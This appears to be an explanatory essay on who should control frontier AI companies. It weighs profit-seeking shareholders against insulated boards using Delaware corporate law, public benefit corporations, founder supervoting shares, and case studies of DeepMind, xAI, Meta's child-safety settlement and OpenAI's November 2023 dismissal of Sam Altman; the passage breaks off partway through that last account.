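# Who Should Control Frontier AI Companies: Profit-Seeking Corporations, Small Insulated Boards and the Case Against Both

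## How companies are controlled, and the argument against two ways of controlling AI firms

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their decisions, such as when to release a model and how much to test it first, can affect people who own no shares in them and have never used their products. All three companies profess to work for the benefit of humanity, as Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of their legal structures, but those structures differ considerably. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary profit-seeking corporation. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. Anthropic went public in November 2026, yet trustees with no financial stake elect most of its directors, and its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*,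 Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who in such a company gets to say no when commercial interest and mission conflict.

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who runs a company, who can overrule them and who can replace them. Two approaches dominate the debate about AI companies. One leaves control with shareholders who want a return. The other gives it to an insulated board, meaning a board (or a body that appoints one) whose members investors cannot remove by ordinary vote. Each has serious critics, some of whom reject both.

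### Shareholders, directors and managers

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and Delaware law sets the usual pattern of corporate control. Shareholders supply capital, elect the directors and vote on a few major transactions, such as mergers. The directors, acting together as a board, have the legal power to manage the company. They set its long-term strategy and hire and fire its chief executive. The chief executive and other managers run the business from day to day and give the directors most of their information about it. A shareholder who objects to a product launch therefore cannot stop it directly, but can vote for different directors, sell the shares or, in some circumstances, sue.

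Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that care means gathering the facts that matter to a decision and reading critically what managers supply, while loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for oneself. Loyalty also rules out breaking the law for profit, however large.

Courts seldom punish a decision merely because it turned out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a board if most of its directors had no conflicting interest and they acted in good faith and with due care. Directors fail the test of care only if they are grossly negligent, and even then a company's charter can free them from paying damages, though it cannot do so for disloyalty. The reasoning is that shareholders want directors to take sensible risks, and directors who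 fear a lawsuit over every failure will avoid those risks.

Delaware law also leans towards shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. The business judgment rule largely removes this constraint on everyday decisions. Directors who delay a model's release by six months for testing can argue that an accident would drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, and a court will almost certainly defer to them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, accept that safety-minded managers have considerable leeway, though they think legal and business norms still push managers towards profit.

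Courts can overrule directors who openly put something else ahead of the shareholders. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a poison pill, a device that makes it very costly for an investor to build up a bigger stake, at the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The founders had adopted it to protect the site's uncommercial character from eBay, a minority shareholder. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, interprets the ruling to mean that directors of a for-profit company cannot protect a culture at shareholders' expense.

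### What a public benefit corporation changes

Since 2013, Delaware has let companies avoid strict shareholder primacy by organizing as public benefit corporations (PBCs), as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A PBC seeks profit and has shareholders, but it also names a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety without having to justify the choice as profitable, but they may also favor profit over safety.

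Enforcement is much weaker than the wording of the duty suggests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. They satisfy their duty to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, may sue over how directors weigh the public benefit against other interests. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% is $30 billion, so a stock market listing lets far more investors sue. Someone injured by a company's product can bring an ordinary injury claim, but cannot ask a court to make the directors give public harm its due weight.

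The public also has no right to see the directors' reasoning. A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit, using objectives and standards that the board picks. It does not have to publish the report or get outside certification.

No Delaware court ruled on the duties of PBC directors until July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) describes a private PBC that needed money and agreed to a financing that let investors raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Current and former shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors must instead balance all three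 interests. He dismissed the claims largely because the shareholders had complained about their financial interests and had not challenged the balancing as a whole.

That helps directors who want to give weight to the public, but is not much help to anyone who thinks they have given it too little. According to Variant, no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first PBC statute, and shareholders can drop the status by a simple majority vote.

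### Two claims that need separate evidence

The case against both ways of controlling AI companies combines two claims. The first is that profit-seeking owners neglect harm to outsiders. Economists call such harm an externality, which is any effect of a company's decision, good or bad, on people outside the company. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit because they believed that the public would suffer if a company with private profit motives developed artificial general intelligence.

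Many past cases support this claim. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol among the harmful products that companies have sold for profit. He rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after the company has satisfied everyone with a legitimate claim on it. Companies distribute profits along the way, and shareholders often recover more than they invested from companies that never pay for the damage they cause. Limited liability also protects shareholders, who can normally lose no more than the price of their shares.

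Shareholders with consciences do not necessarily solve the problem. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes an argument by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. If a bidder offers a premium for a company, planning to run it more profitably and more harmfully, each small shareholder knows that their own shares will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who foresee this adopt the harmful policy themselves to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". Their argument applies, however, only when ownership is spread among many shareholders. A founder with supervoting shares, which carry votes far out of proportion to their value, does not have to fear a hostile bidder and is free to run the company scrupulously or recklessly.

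Defenders of the ordinary corporation think companies should pursue profit while governments make harm expensive enough that companies avoid it. Strine is closer to this view than his list might suggest. He wants tight outside rules, starting with strict liability, under which injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Hart and Zingales reply that no government can make companies bear the cost of every harm, and that a company can sometimes avoid a harm for less than it would cost to clean up later. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that AI regulators may know far less than the companies, and that governments in an arms race may not want to restrain the technology at all.

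The second claim is that outsiders can neither check nor trust a few directors who act on private information. This is a problem of information asymmetry, in which the people who decide know things that those affected, or those meant to supervise them, cannot see. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who had sat on many nonprofit boards, described a version of it in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022). The boards he describes have complete formal power, meet every few months, often know almost nothing about the organisation, and answer to nobody, because only the directors can remove a director. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) objects on behalf of investors. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profit and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of it to sacrifice.

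Directors may judge a risk well and still be unable to convince others to trust their judgment, because the evidence is confidential or because they cannot explain it quickly enough. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later wrote in an article that TIME quoted that self-regulation without outside oversight will be unenforceable.

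Many people have argued against either control by profit-seeking investors or control by small insulated boards. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, makes both arguments and presents neither as new. He writes that investors put powerful pressure on boards to give up social goals, but that if a board escapes this pressure, it is unclear who will hold it to its mission. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* raises the same two concerns, about power held by a few people and about companies' poor record on externalities.

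### A release worth $50 billion

The interests of a company's owners and those of outsiders can diverge widely. In a hypothetical case, a company worth $1.5 trillion can release a model that will earn it $50 billion, but the release has a 0.1% chance of destroying the company and doing $100 trillion of harm to outsiders.

Shareholders have an expected loss of 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion, which reduces their expected gain from $50 billion to $48.5 billion. Society as a whole, including shareholders, also bears an expected loss of 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, so its expected net loss is $51.5 billion. Directors who follow shareholder primacy and calculate honestly will therefore release the model.

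The result depends heavily on the size of the risk:

| Chance of disaster | Shareholders expect ($ billion) | Society as a whole expects ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +49.85 | +39.85 |
| 0.1% | +48.5 | −51.5 |
| 1% | +35 | −965 |
| 5% | −25 | −5,025 |

Shareholders break even on the release if the risk of disaster is about one in 30, but society breaks even at about one in 2,000. Between those two figures, the release is a good bet for shareholders and a bad one for society as a whole. The threat of lawsuits would not close this gap. A company worth $1.5 trillion cannot pay for more than 1.5% of a $100 trillion disaster, and the shareholders' break-even figure already assumes they lose their entire stake.

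These figures count the $50 billion in full even if disaster follows, and they leave out what users gain beyond what they pay. If that gain were $60 billion, the release would leave society $8.5 billion better off at the original risk of 0.1%, and directors would be wrong to refuse it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise this concern about nonprofits, which they think could be too cautious and delay large benefits.

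An insulated board whose members care about everyone equally and have no money at stake would not have this conflict of interest, but it would still need to estimate the risk. The directors should release a model if their tests indicate a risk of 0.01%, but not if they indicate 0.1%. People outside the company cannot see the tests, and they would learn little from the outcome, since a release at either level of risk will almost certainly go well. A board whose estimate is wrong by a factor of ten could therefore release models for a long time without a visible failure.

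### Accountable to whom?

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. A board can be highly accountable to the company's owners and barely accountable to the public. Shareholders of an ordinary company can replace the directors and, within limits, sue them. Profits and the share price also give shareholders a rough public measure of the directors' performance. None of this helps people who bear risks from the company's products but own no shares. The more effectively shareholders can punish a board for lost profit, the harder it is for the board to turn down the $50 billion release.

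Insulating the board weakens its accountability to owners but does not by itself make it accountable to the public. Public accountability has to come from outside the company, through regulators, courts, public prosecutors or elections. Tallarita points out that usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and that the attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to do it often. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to decide which harms the world should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. The same objection applies equally to an altruistic trustee.

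Four questions help in comparing one arrangement with another.

1. Who decides? Formal power can mislead here, since a board may have the last word while the chief executive writes its agenda.
2. What do they know, and can anyone else examine the same evidence?
3. Who can remove them, and by what means? An ordinary shareholder vote, a large supermajority and a court order are very different hurdles.
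4. What do they lose if they are wrong? Directors can err by releasing too early or by holding back too long, and an arrangement may punish only one of these.

Karnofsky similarly thinks that whoever is in charge of a task should have the power and enough time to do it, clear responsibility for it and some consequence for failure. Directors elected by shareholders would risk their seats by refusing the $50 billion release. If they approved it and it went badly, they would at worst lose the company, whose value is tiny next to the damage. Directors of a self-selecting board could refuse without losing their seats, but they could also approve the release carelessly and stay on unless their colleagues objected or the company collapsed.

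### What does not follow

The case against insulated boards does not follow from the case against profit-seeking owners. Owners may neglect outsiders because they collect the gains and bear little of the damage, but this does not show how well people without a stake would judge a risk, or whether they would show anyone their evidence. It is therefore consistent to distrust profit-seeking owners and favour insulated boards, which is roughly the reasoning behind the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone could also object only to insulated boards, since investors have their own reasons to distrust board members they cannot remove.

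Private information is a problem in ordinary companies too. Strine recalls that the directors of the energy company Enron, most of them respectable people, apparently did not know that its supposed protection against a fall in its share price consisted almost entirely of Enron shares. Shareholders had every legal right to replace those directors but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. The second claim is therefore strongest when it combines secrecy with the absence of anyone who can remove the board, and each needs to be shown separately.

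If both models are rejected, somebody still has to decide about the release, and the obvious candidates face the same four questions. Governments answer to voters, at least in democracies, but they may know less than the company and have military uses in mind. In an interview that *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes critically, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He prefers some form of joint oversight by several democracies, which he expects would take years. *We need to democratize AI*, by Landemore and Tasioulas, proposes citizens' assemblies. An assembly would include people who bear the risk, but its members would start out knowing less than anyone else involved and would lose nothing in particular from a wrong decision.

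Some proposals mix forms of control. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest giving government appointees one or a few board seats, well short of a majority. Matteo Gatti, reviewing an earlier article by Tallarita for Jotwell, lists vetoes for directors appointed by affected groups, a right for those groups to sue, and executive pay tied to goals other than the share price. Gatti offers these as open questions, and Tallarita thinks the design problem may be insoluble. Part of the difficulty is that fixing one defect can bring back the other. For example, an investor override, which lets a large majority of shareholders abolish or overrule an insulated body, makes that body accountable to the same people who expected to make $48.5 billion from the release.

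## Alphabet, Meta and xAI: AI development inside profit-seeking corporations

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Meta runs its own AI laboratories alongside Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, became part of the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. All three parent companies are ordinary business corporations, not PBCs. At a congressional hearing in July 2020, Representative Jamie Raskin asked the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google whether any of them ran a benefit corporation or had considered it. Nobody answered, according to Fast Company's *Don’t be fooled by AI companies’ ‘ethics washing’*. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* notes.

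### How investors put pressure on managers

Investors influence a listed company mostly through its share price, and seldom tell it what to do. If they think the company is falling behind, they sell, and the price drops, which makes everyone who still holds shares poorer, including its managers. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Investors already feared that Microsoft and OpenAI had overtaken Google. A manager could have concluded from the fall that Google should test its products more carefully, or that it should hurry. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that this pressure will grow as investors use AI to read market sentiment and trade on it almost immediately.

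Stock-based pay ties executives' personal wealth to the share price. SpaceX has granted Musk 1.3 billion shares that he will earn only if the company reaches a series of market-value targets, colonises Mars and builds data centres in space, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Such an award gives an executive a strong reason to dislike anything that lowers the company's value, including a long delay for safety tests.

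A company that needs new capital also has to please prospective investors. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and $12.7 billion of its $20.7 billion in capital spending went to AI, according to filing excerpts cited in Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion. Investors have the most bargaining power just before such a sale, when they can still refuse to buy.

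Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, such as a request for a report on some risk. Most of these votes are advisory, but strong support for a proposal embarrasses the board. Investors have sometimes helped to change how AI companies behave. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes how nonprofit research on police use of facial recognition stirred up employees and investors, and how several competing companies changed their practices after the 2020 protests against racism and police brutality. Because many groups were pushing for change, it is hard to tell how much the investors contributed.

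Takeover bids and lawsuits are rarer and harder to ignore. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's bid, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. A Tesla shareholder who owned nine shares persuaded a court to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package, but a higher court restored it in late 2025. Such suits help outsiders only when their interests happen to coincide with the shareholders'.

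### The case for running AI companies for profit

Profit is a poor measure of what a company does for the world, but outsiders can check it because companies report it every quarter, auditors examine it, and anyone can compare it with a rival's. Boston 25 News notes that public benefit will probably be much harder to measure, especially in a field whose leaders expect AI to cure cancer and make everyone prosperous. If directors may count a future cure for cancer as a benefit, they can justify almost any release.

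Listed companies must also publish audited accounts and warn investors about important risks, and investors can sue over false statements. Outsiders learned far more about xAI's spending once SpaceX filed to go public than they had known while xAI was private. However, financial disclosures need not include the results of a model's safety tests. Where disclosure falls short, defenders of corporate control rely on liability law to make harm expensive for companies.

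Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that nobody can hold directors to account if they must serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders, because they can defend almost any decision as good for one of these groups. Shareholders lose some control, and the other groups get no power to enforce the directors' promises. Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that such promises weaken support for laws that would protect outsiders.

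Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at a 2019 statement in which more than 180 American chief executives promised to serve all stakeholders. If the promise had meant a real change of direction, the companies' boards should have approved it, so they wrote to the companies to ask. Of the 48 that replied, only one reported that its board had approved the statement. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), written with Kobi Kastiel, examined more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states that let directors consider the interests of employees and communities. The directors bargained for higher prices for shareholders, and often for benefits for executives, but obtained almost nothing for anyone else.

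This is good evidence against relying on ordinary directors to look after everybody. It is weaker evidence against trustees with no financial stake, because shareholders elected these companies' directors and most of the decision-makers stood to gain from a higher share price.

### Do diversified shareholders already bear the harm?

Most large investors own shares in many companies. Index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index, and big pension funds own part of nearly every large listed company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that the funds with trillions of dollars in frontier AI also own the companies that are putting AI into lending, hiring and maintenance. If an AI disaster wrecked those companies, the funds would lose money on them too. Some people conclude that diversified shareholders already bear the wider harm and have a selfish reason to prevent it.

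The argument is partly right. In the hypothetical $50 billion release, people who own shares only in the developer favour going ahead unless the risk of disaster exceeds about one in 30, while society as a whole should stop at about one in 2,000. If each shareholder instead owned the same fraction of every listed company, and a third of the $100 trillion in damage fell on those other companies, the shareholders' break-even point would drop to about one in 700. That is much closer to society's, but they would still favour the release at a risk of one in 1,000. They would oppose it at that level only if nearly half of the damage fell on companies they own.

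Much of the harm from an AI release probably would not reduce the returns of investors who own shares across the whole market. A death costs a portfolio only what it takes away from company profits, and damage to public services, small firms and poor countries may barely affect share prices. The same investors also own chipmakers, cloud providers and other businesses that profit from faster AI, so considering the whole portfolio might make them favour the release more. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), Tallarita was similarly sceptical that index funds would act to limit climate change, because their portfolios bear only part of the social cost and a manager who runs many funds has a separate duty to each, which makes it hard to sacrifice one fund's returns for another's.

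Even a fund that wanted to prevent the harm would find it difficult. It cannot see the developer's confidential tests. An index fund also cannot sell its shares, because it has to hold whatever is in the index. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* describes a new Nasdaq rule that lets a very large company into the exchange's main index after 15 trading days instead of three months, so index funds must buy its shares almost at once. The Texas Lawbook notes that public pension funds may end up owning SpaceX in the same way, even if they object to how it is run. The funds can still vote, but the founders hold a majority of the votes at all three of these companies.

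### Founders hold most of the votes

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have supervoting shares that carry ten votes each, while the ordinary shares sold to the public carry one. Alphabet has also issued shares with no vote. The figures below for Alphabet and Meta come from the companies' filings.

| Company | Controlling founders | Share of votes | Share of the company | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | about 52% | about 6% in supervoting shares, plus other stock | end of 2024 |
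| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 61% | about 14% | early 2025 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | more than 82% | 42.5% to 48.4%, depending on what counts | mid-2026 |

The lower figure for Musk comes from Corporate Board Member's *Will SpaceX Change The Fiduciary Role Of Corporate Directors?*, published before the listing. The higher figure, from Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026), includes stock options and the 1.3 billion shares that Musk has not yet earned but can already vote.

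A founder can keep control with a much smaller stake than Musk's. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, owning just over one-eleventh of the company is enough for a majority of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) warn in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that Musk could sell much of his stake and stay in charge, and that he may not always be the best person to run SpaceX, even if he is by far the best now.

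SpaceX has gone further than Alphabet and Meta in limiting what shareholders can do. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its supervoting shares elect a majority of the board, and Musk has enough votes to choose the remaining directors. Because one person controls the company, Nasdaq does not require it to have an independent pay committee. Texas law lets SpaceX block lawsuits from shareholders who together own less than 3% of its stock, or $60 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. SpaceX's rules also send disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions. Google and Facebook also gave their founders supervoting shares before going public, but Mint notes that their shareholders could still sue in Delaware.

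Nobody can outvote Musk at SpaceX, but he has described the danger of having too much control. In 2025, he told investors in Tesla, where he had far fewer votes, that he wanted enough control to steer the company but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

The argument for founder control is serious. Whitehead, though worried about founder control, points out that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper, and that short-term market pressure can hold back innovation. Freedom from hostile bidders also lets a careful founder delay a product. Founder control is not confined to companies that put profit first. Anthropic's founders secured 50.1% of the votes before its listing, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

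However, supervoting shares do not make a founder bear the harm that a release does to outsiders. Someone who owns 14% of a company receives 14% of the gain from a risky release and bears 14% of the company's loss, so the release stops being worthwhile financially at the same level of risk as it does for any other shareholder. Founders may still be more careful than other shareholders, but that depends on their character or how much they value their reputation.

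Supervoting shares do not fully protect a company from pressure from the stock market. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost more than half of their value in ten months, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter urging the company to cut its staff costs by a fifth and spend less on virtual reality. Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore the letter, yet Meta dismissed 11,000 employees within weeks. The letter may not have caused the cuts, but a company that pays its staff partly in shares cannot let the share price fall indefinitely.

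### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years afterwards for more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had failed. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

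The founders had little bargaining power. Alphabet owned DeepMind, which had lost £477 million in 2019 and relied on its parent for money. If Alphabet had made DeepMind independent, it would have given up control of a valuable laboratory while continuing to fund it. Alphabet's directors could perhaps have justified that as a way to keep gifted researchers, but no shareholder had any reason to ask for it. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The merger tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products.

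The failure shows how hard it is to add independence after a sale. It does not show that an independent DeepMind would have behaved better, and Alphabet might argue that the laboratory could never have afforded its research alone. Employees have sometimes restrained Google without any change to its legal structure. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts how they leaked details of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to classify drone video, and signed an open letter against it. Google's managers then gave up the work.

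### xAI's short life as a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company. In April it became a benefit corporation, roughly Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it. But the company described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024, when it joined a lawsuit against OpenAI, until at least May 2025.

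Few outsiders noticed the change before news of it came out in August 2025. In December 2024, seven months after the change, Mondaq's legal commentary *From Algorithms To Altruism* was still discussing xAI's benefit status and asking whether investors had overlooked its risks.

The status had never given the public much power, because only insiders such as directors or large shareholders could sue to enforce the company's stated purpose, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups 'Benefiting Humanity'* (2023) explained. Dropping the status may therefore have made little difference to how xAI behaved. But customers, employees and critics cannot rely on a public purpose that a company can give up more than a year before most people find out.

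### Meta's settlement over children's safety

Social media provides the best test of the claim that lawsuits will restrain a profit-seeking company. In 2023, a group of state attorneys general sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding what it knew about the risks. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years. By then, 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia had joined the case, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). Meta denies the allegations, and the deal still needed a judge's approval when it was announced. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) put the maximum slightly lower.

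Shareholders had raised the issue long before. For several years, some of them proposed that Meta set targets for children's safety and report on whether it was meeting them. The board opposed the proposals, and Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them even if every other shareholder had supported them. One proposal in 2024 received about 18% of all votes. According to Proxy Impact, the group that organised it, this was more than half of the votes outside management's control.

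The settlement gives the states much more than the shareholders had requested. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and may speak to the attorneys general directly. By suing, the states obtained the kind of outside check that a majority of independent shareholders had been unable to get.

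It did so late and at a price Meta can easily afford. The full $18 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year, or 2.5% of the $72 billion Meta spent on capital projects in 2025. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) notes that the money goes to state governments rather than the affected families, and that the feed designed to keep users engaged remains the default. Even if Meta's directors had foreseen the full cost years earlier, they might still have decided the practices were worth it.

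The payment terms also reflect how hard it is for one company to be careful when its rivals are not. Meta will owe about $12.7 billion regardless of what its rivals do. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if competitors, including TikTok and YouTube, accept similar measures and payments, and in that case the daily limit for teenagers will drop to one hour. Meta's chief legal officer said the framework could succeed only if other platforms followed. Unlike the shareholders of a single company, the attorneys general can at least try to bring those platforms in.

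An AI company could cause similar harm, slowly and to many users, and similar lawsuits might then work. They would be much less useful against a sudden disaster, because courts act after the damage is done.

### Does legal form change what companies do?

If profit-seeking ownership is the main problem, companies with a different legal form should behave differently. Lévesque's study of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the AI Now Institute, a research group, published on 19 November 2026, examined this. It describes each company's structure, compares its practices with its stated mission, and considers how outsiders might enforce that mission. The three companies differ in legal form, and OpenAI can also be compared over time because its own form has changed. It began as a nonprofit, then added a company that capped investors' profits, and later turned that company into a public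 benefit corporation.

Lévesque found that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. This is mainly because training and running AI systems costs so much that companies with very different charters have to satisfy the same sort of investors. In *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary published two weeks before the study, Lévesque adds that going public will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. It will also let critics buy shares and press the company from within, or use securities law to hold it to what it tells investors.

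The Future of Life Institute's safety ranking of July 2026 partly supports this view. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company scored above a C+ and that the evaluators found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Two of those companies are PBCs and two belong to ordinary corporations. But AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which has a trust, came first. Legal form may therefore make some difference, even if it does not stop companies from weakening their commitments.

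These comparisons cover too few companies to measure how much a corporate structure affects behavior, but they can disprove a sweeping claim about it. One public benefit corporation (PBC) that weakens its commitments under pressure is enough to show that PBC status does not prevent this. To measure how much the status helps, researchers would need companies that differ in little else, and these differ in many other ways. Alphabet can pay for AI research from its advertising business, for example, while Anthropic has had to raise money from investors repeatedly. The founders also chose their companies' structures, and people who worried enough about AI to set up an unusual company might have been just as cautious running an ordinary one.

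The companies also react to one another. If Anthropic weakens a commitment because Google will release a similar model anyway, Google's ownership has changed Anthropic's conduct, and the two companies will look more alike than they would if they didn't compete. A structure could fail in this market and still work well if every developer had to adopt it. Comparing OpenAI and xAI before and after they changed structure avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies, but both were growing quickly and facing new rivals at the time. Researchers also see only part of what boards do. If a board quietly refuses to release a model, outsiders may never hear of it, and the company's structure will appear to have had no effect.

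## OpenAI in November 2023: a small board removes the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four were giving up their seats. Investors had no vote, and no court intervened. People have cited the episode as evidence against insulated boards, against investors and against these particular directors, partly because much of what the directors knew stayed private for years.

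### A nonprofit in charge of a company with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to its stated purpose. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

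By 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. That March, it announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

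Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without getting a seat on the board. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap would constrain anyone, since it was larger than 90% of public companies. Microsoft also had what amounted to a veto over some decisions, which few outsiders knew about. Court filings that GeekWire examined show that "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure, needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the subsidiary's money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The decisions that GeekWire lists do not include dismissing the chief executive.

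Several directors left in 2023, leaving six by November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive.

### The memo

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and the departures of 2023 created that majority.

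After Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, in an email designed to disappear. Sutskever said Altman would have found a way to make the discussions go away if he had learned of them.

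The majority for dismissing Altman was fragile. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Without her, the vote would have been three to two at best.

### From Friday to Tuesday

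Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no time to object to Altman's removal, though accounts differ on when it found out. The directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive the next day. On Friday, she phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman. Scott gave that timing in an email he wrote two days later, which *Why Sam Altman was fired* reprints. But Nadella said at the trial in 2026 that he had heard only after the fact, according to Windows Central's *Satya Nadella believes Sam Altman was fired out of jealousy*.

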